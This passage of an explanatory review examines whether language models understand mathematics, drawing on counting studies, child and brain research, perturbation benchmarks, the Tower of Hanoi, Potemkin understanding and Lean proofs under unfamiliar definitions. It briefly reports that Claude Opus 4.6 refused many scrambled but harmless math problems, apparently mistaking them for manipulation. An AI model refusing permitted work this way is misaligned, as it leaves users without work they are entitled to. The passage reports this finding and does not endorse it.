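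Models might also lose count because their memory is limited, rather than because they lack understanding. If so, a second task that takes up memory should make them lose count sooner. When Claude Sonnet 5 also had to follow a chain of words, its counting capacity fell by a third. Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity fell by 19% when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, but it fell by 9% when the model was given irrelevant text of the same length, and the difference could be due to chance. The other second tasks had no clear effect, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

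When a model has the right count internally but gives a wrong answer, it is fair to say that the answer understates what the model can do. On longer sequences even the internal count is inexact, but that doesn't show a lack of understanding. A person who has lost their place among 300 marks doesn't have the right total in their head either, but they have a method that would work for any number of marks if they could keep their place. The question is whether the models have such a method.

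### Give me three

Psychologists have had the same problem with young children. A two-year-old who points at toys while saying "one, two, three, four, five" seems to be counting. In studies published in 1990 and 1992, Karen Wynn asked children like this to hand over a certain number of toys. Most two-and-a-half-year-olds gave one toy when she asked for one, but when she asked for two or more, most grabbed a handful, and its size was unrelated to the number she had asked for.

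*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) reports that children often learn what "one" to "four" mean in order, and then generalize to larger numbers. By then they have grasped the cardinal principle, which is that the last word of a count gives the size of the collection. The psychologist Susan Carey explains this step as bootstrapping, in which number words start as placeholders, a list of sounds in a fixed order, and gain meaning as the child connects them with experience.

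A child can follow the counting procedure without understanding the principle behind it. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre et al., 2006) describes children who give the last word of a count as the answer even when they have badly miscounted. These children seem to follow a rule about which word to say. *How Counting Represents Number* reports tests on 73 children aged two to four. Those who could hand over the right number of items for only some of the number words they knew were good at the counting procedure, but only those who succeeded with every number tested understood that moving to the next word corresponds to adding one item.

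These findings make the argument against language models much stronger. A child who has the principle can apply it to toys, claps or stairs, but Claude Sonnet 5 loses count far sooner when section signs replace the commas between items. Limited memory is a poor explanation, since the number of items is the same. Children don't seem to have this problem. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (Dowker, 2023) describes a study of 75 children aged four to eight whose counting was unaffected by whether the things they counted were living. The argument is that a model's correct counts come from habits that fit familiar kinds of text, much as a young child's recitation fits a familiar routine, and that the model has no general idea of number.

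One reply is that skill in counting and grasp of the principle don't always go together in children, either. Dowker also reports a study of 80 four-year-olds in which 22% of those who counted objects well grabbed a handful when asked for a number of them, while 41% of those who counted badly used counting to find the right number. A child can therefore miscount and still know what counting is for. Children can also count well without grasping the rest of the concept. *The Development of Cardinal Extension* (Le, Schneider and Barner, 2025) reports experiments in which some children who could count large sets accurately still didn't infer that two equal sets should have the same number word.

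It also matters that the psychologists were studying how children learn. Small children get much of their idea of number from counting things, because they have few other sources. A language model trains on textbooks that define the whole numbers, prove that there is no largest one and explain what it means for two collections to match one to one. It could acquire the abilities that make up the concept of number in a very different order, and become good at proofs about whole numbers before it is good at counting.

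This reply refutes the claim that models have no grasp of number at all, but it doesn't explain their errors with the section signs. The four-year-olds who counted badly may have lost their place, skipping a toy or pointing at one twice, whereas changing the separator changes neither the items nor how many there are. Models have some counting skill that carries over from one symbol to another, but when they count without tools, it is less general than an ordinary five-year-old's.

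### Calculation and the rest of mathematics

Even if models have a poor grasp of counting, it doesn't follow that they have a poor grasp of groups or geometry. Researchers have used brain scans and studied patients with brain damage to see whether these abilities are separate in people.

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities academics of equal standing. Each person heard 72 mathematical statements from algebra, analysis, topology and geometry, and 18 statements about history and nature. One of the mathematical ones was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant". After each statement, participants had four seconds to decide whether it was true, false or meaningless.

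The mathematicians got 63% and 65% of the two kinds of statement right. The other academics got 64% of the general statements right but only 37% of the mathematical ones, where guessing would give 33%. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, regions on both sides of the brain became active, including the intraparietal sulcus, which also responds to numbers. All four branches of mathematics activated these regions, while language areas showed little activity.

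In expert mathematicians, advanced mathematics is largely separate from language, but Amalric and Dehaene's study doesn't show that it is separate from arithmetic. Simple subtractions such as 7 − 2 activated areas that overlapped entirely with those for advanced mathematics. The overlap remained when the researchers left out every statement that referred even indirectly to numbers. If anything, this supports the view that higher mathematics grows out of a sense of number. But in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari said we don't yet know whether arithmetic lays the foundation for advanced concepts or whether becoming an expert changes how people do arithmetic.

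A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Patients who have lost an ability provide better evidence about that. Hittmair-Delazer, Sailer and Benke (1995), in *Impaired Arithmetic Facts But Intact Conceptual Knowledge*, studied a highly educated young man who had trouble with basic arithmetic after a bone marrow transplant, radiation and chemotherapy. He couldn't solve problems such as 2 + 3, but he could still work with algebraic expressions, understand complicated word problems and apply the general principles of arithmetic.

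Dowker describes several similar cases. After a stroke, a patient known as DRC did badly on whole-number arithmetic but about as well as healthy people on fractions, decimals and numerical reasoning. Another, Mr N, couldn't reliably add 2 and 2, but he could tell which of two two-digit numbers was larger and reject sums that were wildly wrong. A third patient showed the opposite pattern, failing at approximation but still able to do some exact sums from memory.

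These patients show that someone can understand a good deal of mathematics without being able to calculate. But they had learned to calculate before they fell ill, so they don't show that anyone could understand mathematics without learning arithmetic first. No patient closely matches the case of language models, which have never been able to count long runs of identical letters.

### Tests made for people

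In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter, a mathematics professor, finds the models' mix of strengths and weaknesses unlike anything in students. The main example comes from ChatGPT-5-Instant, a now outdated OpenAI model that answered without long reasoning. It could work out what share of prime numbers have the form $x^2 + 3y^2$ (half), which normally takes years of university study, but it repeatedly failed to prove a result that Vatter gives to first-year students.

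The result is that if you choose $n + 1$ numbers from 1 to $2n + 1$, two of them will be coprime, meaning they have no common divisor except 1. When $n = 4$, you choose five numbers from 1 to 9. Neighbouring numbers are always coprime, so the model grouped the nine numbers as {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {9}. But you could choose one number from each of these five groups. The model often forgot about the 9, or argued that 9 is coprime to every even number because it is odd, although 9 and 6 are both divisible by 3. The groups {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8, 9} solve the problem. If you choose 1, it is coprime to every other number, and if you don't, your five numbers must include both members of one of the four pairs.

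Vatter can't imagine that a person who had learned enough algebraic number theory for the first problem would make that mistake in the second. The reasoning version of the model usually found a correct proof after a couple of minutes, often by writing the same bad argument, finding the flaw and starting again. So part of the failure came from too little computation, but the model still lacked the sense that something was wrong that stops most mathematicians from writing such an argument down.

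Human ability can be uneven too. Dowker describes a university student with a top grade in A-level mathematics who did outstandingly on a set of numerical tests, except for subtraction with borrowing, where she scored zero. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research organization Epoch AI that mathematicians differ greatly in how they think and what they can prove. Litt suggested treating a model as one more mathematician with strengths and weaknesses, and not reading too much into the pattern when there are only a few models. But Litt was mostly describing differences between specialists, who can all be expected to manage a first-year proof.

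Queloz and Beckmann warned against assuming that a model's abilities go together as a person's do, and the blog post *Performance and Competence* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks takes the same view of machines in general. Even in people, related abilities don't always go together. Dowker found that skill at estimating sums correlated with skill at deriving new sums from known ones in ordinary schoolchildren, but not significantly among 204 children with arithmetical difficulties.

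Dai and Fan found that language models' counting capacity had a correlation of only 0.24 with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 0.60, but differences in general ability explained it. Counting capacity is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on hard problems, and finding out whether it understands a topic such as groups requires testing it on that topic directly.

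## Do correct answers survive when the problem is changed?

A test tells us little about a model if its training data contained the questions and answers. Researchers can seldom rule out such contamination, because models train on much of the public web, where most popular test sets are posted. One way around the problem is a perturbation test, which changes a question but keeps its mathematics, so that a memorized answer is no longer correct. In 2024, such changes made many models much less accurate. The best models of 2026 lose little accuracy when names, numbers or wording change, but they still tend to accept premises that can't be true.

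### Remembered answers

*The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), reports that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one. The newer exam was therefore probably a little easier, but the models tested did worse on it. Contamination may explain this, since the 2024 problems had had more time to get into training data.

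Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model might have memorized 190 without being able to work it out. If a perturbation test changes Friday's number to 50, the answer becomes 50 + 58 + 100 = 208, and the memorized answer is wrong.

The size of the drop is easy to misread. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share $m$ of the test questions and can solve a share $r$ of all questions without remembering them. If the questions it remembers are no easier or harder than the rest, then

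$$\text{original score} = m + (1 - m)r, \qquad \text{altered score} = r, \qquad \text{drop} = m(1 - r).$$

If two models have each memorized half the answers, one that can solve 60% of the questions will drop by 20 points when the problems are changed, while one that can solve 96% will drop by only 2. A small drop therefore shows that a model seldom depends on the answers it has memorized, not that it has memorized few. How often it depends on them is more relevant to whether it understands than how many it has memorized.

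### New names and numbers

The best-known perturbation test is based on GSM8K, a 2021 set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them.

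For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the high end of the scores on the altered ones. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made only a little difference. The researchers suspected that the original questions had leaked into the training data. They concluded that the models were matching each problem to similar ones from training rather than reasoning.

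They also noted how much scores varied between versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, although every version required the same reasoning. But each version had only 100 questions. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, chance alone will typically put about 16 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such tests. The spread is therefore weak evidence that the differences between versions affected the model.

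The drop in average scores is also less general than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models, allowing for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought was not significant. Adjusting for this removed the effect in about half of the eight.

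The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2, a small model, no longer did worse on the altered problems once it could write a program to do the calculation, so its trouble was probably with arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. All the models they retested had under 30 billion parameters. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, from ICLR Blogposts, points out that nearly all the open-weight models in the original study were also small.

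### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy dropped much more when they added a clause that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In the kiwi problem, they added that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones from Sunday's 88 and answered 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

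Clauses of this kind cut accuracy by up to 65%. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and without the extra clause, usually didn't help. The researchers inferred that models turn phrases into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying at any mention of a discount.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more charitable explanation. People who write word problems usually mention a number because it matters, so a sensible reader might use it. The original clauses were never published, so the post's experiment used new ones that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all did much worse with these clauses. The original study found a drop from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o.

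GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the total. On the remaining 117 questions, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points.

This is good evidence that many apparent failures came from unclear questions. But a language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, and if models share a tendency to treat harmless remarks as instructions to subtract, the check would remove the clauses that expose it. When a second model did the same check, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still too small to distinguish from zero. People would be better judges, though. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the kiwi example well, since the question asks only how many kiwis Oliver has.

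### Where the plan goes wrong

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced this kind of mistake inside Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 80 layers. One of their examples is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. Qu and Gomes found that the model works on such problems in four stages:

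1. By layer 22, it has dropped the details of the story. A probe can no longer tell whether the problem is about Janet or ducks.
2. By layer 36, it has planned the operations, which here means subtracting twice and then multiplying.
3. At layer 40, it puts in the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2.
4. By the last layer, it has computed the answer.

The first stage helps to explain why new names make so little difference. To find out which stage an irrelevant clause disrupts, the researchers compared problems containing a distracting clause with versions containing a harmless clause of similar length with the same numbers. They chose the distracting clauses by hand so that none changed the answer. When they copied the model's internal states for the harmless question into its work on the distracting one, the model recovered completely if they did so at any layer before 22, but by layer 36 the copying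 made almost no difference. The distracting clause had therefore corrupted the plan before the model put the numbers in.

They also identified 297 attention heads that took part in the planning. Switching these off cut accuracy from 100% to 2% on problems the model normally solved, while switching off 297 heads elsewhere cut it only to 98%. With the planning heads off, 91% of the failures the researchers sampled came from wrong or missing operations. When they doubled the output of the 134 heads that counteracted the distraction, the model solved 51% of the problems it had been getting wrong. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads elsewhere led it to solve 19%, so part of the gain might have come from disturbing the model in almost any way.

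The model has an orderly method that separates the structure of a problem from its story and numbers, so these results don't fit the claim that it only matches problems to ones it has seen. A distracting clause can overwhelm one part of that method. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, this is mainly a weak hold. However, the experiment covers only one model from 2024 in detail, and the model might form the same plan whether the clause confused it or it took the clause as a hint.

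### New problems and other number bases

Changing an old problem leaves its structure intact, so some researchers write new problems instead. In 2024, a team led by Hugh Zhang wrote GSM1k, a set of problems that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty. They kept the problems private so that later models couldn't train on them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that the team attributed part of the drop in scores on this retest to memorization.

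Researchers can also keep the rule but change the setting to an unfamiliar one, such as arithmetic in base 9. There, each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so 35 means three nines and five. To add 35 and 46, you add 5 and 6 to get eleven, write 2 and carry a nine, then add 3, 4 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 82. A model that answers 81 has added in base 10. The carrying rule is the same in both bases, but base 10 is far more common in training data. The best-known study of such variants is *Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Wu and colleagues (2024), which Golsefid cites as evidence that models often recite procedures instead of reasoning robustly.

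We might expect models to make mistakes in base 9, because the dials of the helix described earlier suit base 10 and don't give the last digit in base 9. A model that has to answer at once would need some other mechanism, but one that can write out its working could carry digits step by step. People who grew up with base 10 also make mistakes in base 9. Failure is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand place value if it had to answer without written working, and much better evidence if it had plenty of room to write.

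### How recent models do

Changing the names and numbers in a problem now lowers a good model's accuracy very little. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic problems. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions, a drop of 1.3 percentage points. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the altered version in 5.

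By the formula above, a drop of that size would fit a model that had memorized nearly 40% of the original answers but could solve almost all the problems anyway. Writing Python programs didn't make Haiku more robust. With a single program per problem, the drop was 1.7 points, though the differences between methods could be due to chance. In a problem about how long a man spends writing to his pen pals, Haiku correctly answered 3 hours when it worked in ordinary prose. When it wrote and ran code one step at a time, its arithmetic was correct, but it kept answering 6, apparently because it also counted the letters he received.

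In April 2026, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried much stranger changes on harder problems. They left the mathematics of the 2024 and 2025 AIME alone but scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, alternating the words of two problems, or writing the text down one column of a grid and up the next. Each prompt explained how to undo the change, except where inserted double negatives needed no explanation. The average drops differed enormously:

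| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly because it refused to answer |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety training made it mistake scrambled text for an attempt to manipulate it. Claude's score is almost no evidence of its mathematical ability.

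The other large drops are also hard to interpret, because a model has to unscramble a problem before solving it, and working with individual letters is hard for a model that reads text as tokens. On the 2024 exam, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across a grid and 65% when it ran up and down. Any answer that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. The mathematics was the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from trouble reading the grid or from reaching that limit while reading it.

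In a second experiment, the researchers removed the scrambling, gave each model several ordinary problems in one prompt, and scored only the last. Every open-weight model did worse on that problem than when given the identical problem alone. In the models they examined, between 10% and 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier, unrelated problems. The models' own written working seems to distract them, much as the detail about small kiwis did.

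Golsefid's study tests gentler changes to the 100 original GSM-Symbolic problems, including rewording, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences and padding. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash withstood even the strongest form of every change. The older GPT-4o-mini did much worse when problems contained irrelevant sentences.

But all four models in the study did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to object. For example, a question might have a family eat 20 eggs from a basket of 16. The three larger models objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number. The instructions had asked for a number, which may have encouraged this. Under the same instructions, though, when a question left out needed information, they said so over 90% of the time.

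Newer models may have the same weakness. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 completed 96.4% of a set of scientific tasks correctly, but its score fell by 31 points when the tasks contained an invalid premise. These tasks weren't mathematical, so they show only that more capable models can still accept invalid premises too readily. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of olympiad-style problems on which frontier models lose accuracy when the problems are reworded or otherwise altered. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such losses are.

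Failing to notice a false premise seems to be stronger evidence against mathematical understanding than failing to read a scrambled page. Someone who knows what subtraction means in a story about eggs should notice when the story takes away more eggs than there are. The models can certainly compute that 16 − 20 is negative, so they are probably failing to check the result against the story.

### The Tower of Hanoi

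Another way to change a problem is to make it longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs, a stack of disks sits on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n - 1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the $n - 1$ disks on top of it. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves, then

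$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad T(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. The method is the same for any number of disks, so someone who understands it for five also understands it for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but with eight or more, hardly any of the solutions in its reasoning were correct. The other models' accuracy also collapsed at some point. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt contained the full method for solving the puzzle, the models failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain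 level of complexity.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test had measured the models' ability to write very long lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two other models nearly always succeeded when asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The reply describes this testing as preliminary.

Simple arithmetic shows how far the lack of room can explain the failures. Claude could write at most 64,000 tokens. The table assumes ten tokens per move, and its last column gives the chance of a perfect list if a model gets 1% of moves wrong:

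| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

With 13 disks or more, a complete list of moves wouldn't fit within the limit, so a failure isn't evidence about reasoning. With eight disks, the list takes up only a small part of the limit, so the models must have failed for another reason. Occasional slips explain some of these failures, since a single wrong move spoils the whole list. But slips at a constant rate would also have spoiled many of the five-disk lists, which Claude got almost entirely right. Its reliability seems to fall as the task gets longer, as Hou and colleagues found with long addition.

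*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without long reasoning, was given the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were legal, but on the 23rd it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. After 40 more moves, its output stated that the puzzle was solved. The model had failed to track the disks' positions, and it still had plenty of room for more output.

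Both sides can therefore be partly right. The models could state a correct general method, which any account of understanding the puzzle should include. Carrying out the method reliably for 255 steps is a different ability, which they lacked, and giving them the method didn't help because they already had one. People with pencil and paper also make mistakes in long, dull procedures, though someone who understands the puzzle would probably notice a large disk sitting on a small one.

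The program is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models had surely seen the solution many times. A better test would change the rules, for example by allowing disks to move only between neighbouring pegs. The shortest solution then takes $3^n - 1$ moves, and the textbook program makes illegal moves. A model that understood why the usual method works could adapt it by moving the smaller disks from one end peg to the other before each step of the largest disk, and once more at the end.

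### What could still be memorized

A perturbation test can become contaminated. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates and problems in 2024, so Claude Haiku 4.5, released a year later, may have trained on them. Even if it didn't, it may have trained on similar problems. Developers now use programs to generate huge numbers of practice problems, as the *K2-Horizon* team did, and many of these probably come from similar templates.

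A model trained on thousands of versions of a problem can learn the template instead of the answers. In the kiwi problem, the template is to add Friday's number, Saturday's number and twice Friday's number. This is a real ability that works for numbers the model has never seen, but it is close to what Skemp called rules without reasons. Changing the names and numbers can't show that a model is relying on a template, because the template already allows for those changes.

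To expose memorization, a test has to change the problem so that the learned solution is wrong, as the new rule does in the Tower of Hanoi. The two-squares theorem allows a similar test. A model that has memorized the algebraic proof for $a^2 + b^2$ can repeat it with any numbers. To prove the corresponding result for $a^2 + 2b^2$, it has to replace $(ac - bd)^2 + (ad + bc)^2$ with $(ac - 2bd)^2 + 2(ad + bc)^2$. A textbook may contain that proof too, but the test can then replace the coefficient 2 with 3, 7 or 1,001, and finally ask for one proof that covers them all.

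## Can models use the concepts they can define?

A student who can define a group in her own words can probably recognize one too. A correct definition from a language model is weaker evidence of that ability, because its training data contain many copies of the definition. Researchers therefore ask models to use the concepts they define, for example by telling examples from non-examples or by proving theorems from unfamiliar definitions. Small models often fail at these tasks. The leading models of 2025 did much better, but they still proved fewer theorems when the definitions were unfamiliar.

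### Why a definition is good evidence in people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short exam can show whether a person understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each misunderstanding affects everything they do with the concept. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define haikus wrongly, write them wrongly and reject correct ones, so a single question is enough to expose the mistake.

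They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that gives 1 to every valid use of the concept and 0 to every invalid one. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*,$$

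and no smaller part of $S$ would do. A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. But a model's interpretation might lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. It could define a haiku correctly and then write one with eight syllables in the middle line. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

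### The Potemkin rate

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The Potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers double the rate so that 1 means the model did no better than guessing.

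The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Because of the doubling, 0.55 means the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

Only nine of the concepts were mathematical, and all nine came from game theory. They included strict dominance (a strategy that is always better than the others, whatever the opponent does) and Nash equilibrium (a choice of strategies that no player has a reason to change alone). The other 23 were literary techniques and psychological biases. The rates for game theory were:

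| Model | Classifying (1 = chance) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The results for generation look very poor, but each figure is based on at most nine answers, and the tasks required more than understanding the concept. A model might have to invent a game in which one player chooses the first action with a given probability at equilibrium, which takes some algebra. For a symmetric game, the prompt could require every payoff to be different, even across players. Taken literally, this is impossible, because two players who choose the same strategy in a symmetric game get the same payoff.

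A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its own answer was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.88 in game theory and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, so neither could reliably classify its own answers. The reasoning models did far better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.02. A model can agree with itself and be wrong both times, but a low score does rule out frequent self-contradiction, the most extreme kind of confusion.

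One objection is that reciting a definition was never a good test of understanding. Most teachers would also want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding several classification questions to the test, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers replied with examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, but scores from people would have been more convincing. The results are also old. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model.

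### Questions about textbook concepts

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, tested concepts closer to abstract mathematics. They took 236 definitions and theorems from a Chinese textbook of university algebra, had one language model write multiple-choice questions about them, and had another remove the poor ones, which left 1,110. Qwen2-Math-7B got 74.3% right, but only 45.9% when it had to answer each question correctly four times, with the options in a different order each time. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 44.8% to 20.3%.

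Gao and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow shortcuts. However, any model that makes occasional mistakes will score lower when it has to get all four versions right. If Qwen had a 74.3% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 30% of the time. It actually did so 45.9% of the time. When the researchers combined several attempts at each version, Qwen's drop shrank from 28 points to 11, so much of the original drop was probably due to inconsistency unrelated to the order of the options.

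They also give the example of GPT-4o, which could correctly recite the Rational Root Theorem but didn't use it. According to the theorem, if a fraction $p/q$ in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, then $p$ divides the constant term and $q$ divides the leading coefficient. For instance, the solution of $2x - 3 = 0$ is $3/2$, where 3 divides the constant term, $-3$, and 2 divides the leading coefficient, 2. When a problem swapped the numerator and the denominator, GPT-4o answered as though nothing had changed.

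### Familiar mathematics under new definitions

A Lean proof must use definitions exactly, so it allows a stricter test. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 exercises from the mathematician Terence Tao's Lean companion to the textbook *Analysis I*. The companion builds the natural numbers, sets, limits and other basic objects from scratch, often in ways that differ from Lean's standard library, Mathlib. *TAOBENCH* supplies the definitions needed to state each exercise and pairs it with a version that uses Mathlib's definitions. People who knew both analysis and Lean checked the pairs. They judged 108 fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, and corrected the other 11.

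The study tested general-purpose models and provers, which are fairly small language models trained specially to write Lean proofs. Each prover had 128 attempts at each exercise, and each general-purpose model had 8. An exercise counted as solved if Lean accepted any of the attempts.

| Model | Kind | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Prover | 72.7% | 49.3% | 23 |
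| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Prover | 70.7% | 37.3% | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Prover | 69.3% | 41.3% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no chain of thought | Prover | 54.7% | 38.0% | 17 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | Prover | 50.0% | 22.0% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 70.0% | 47.3% | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 64.7% | 52.0% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 60.7% | 46.0% | 15 |

On average, the provers' success rate was 26 percentage points lower on Tao's versions of the exercises than on Mathlib's. The gap depended on how many of Tao's own definitions an exercise needed. When it needed none, the provers solved 67% of Tao's versions and 68% of Mathlib's. When it needed ten or more, they solved 6% of Tao's versions and 53% of Mathlib's.

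One of the exercises is to prove the principle of backwards induction. Suppose that whenever a property $P$ holds for $m + 1$, it also holds for $m$. Then if $P$ holds for $n$, it holds for every $m \le n$. For example, if it holds for 3, it must hold for 2, then 1, then 0. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of its 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's.

Tao's version defines addition by two rules, $0 + m = m$ and $(n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1$, where $n + 1$ means the number after $n$. It defines $m \le n$ to mean that $n = m + a$ for some $a$. A natural proof starts from $P(m + a)$ and reduces $a$ by one at a time until only $P(m)$ is left. That requires two facts:

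$$m + 0 = m \qquad \text{and} \qquad m + (a + 1) = (m + a) + 1.$$

These two facts look like the definition, but with the 0 and the $a + 1$ on the other side of the plus sign. A proof cannot yet use the fact that the order of addition doesn't matter, so each needs its own induction. Mathlib already contains both, along with automated tools that apply them.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers have trouble with new definitions, not with harder mathematics. But this example shows that Tao's version can require a longer proof, which would take even a mathematician who fully understood both definitions more time. The prompts included what was needed to state each exercise, but not every earlier result that would help prove it. The drop therefore reflects the combined effect of unfamiliar definitions and extra work.

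There is better evidence that the provers depend on familiar definitions. When the researchers removed Tao's definitions from the prompt, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B still solved 30% of the exercises. Some of these needed no special definitions, but in others the provers used Mathlib's versions of the objects and so avoided the work the exercise was meant to require.

GPT-5.1 adapted much better than the provers to definitions given in the prompt. In set theory, where all five prover results show a large gap, it solved 41 of the 64 exercises with Tao's definitions, while the best prover solved 25. With Mathlib's definitions, GPT-5.1 had no advantage, solving 51 to the prover's 52.

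### Familiar definitions under new names

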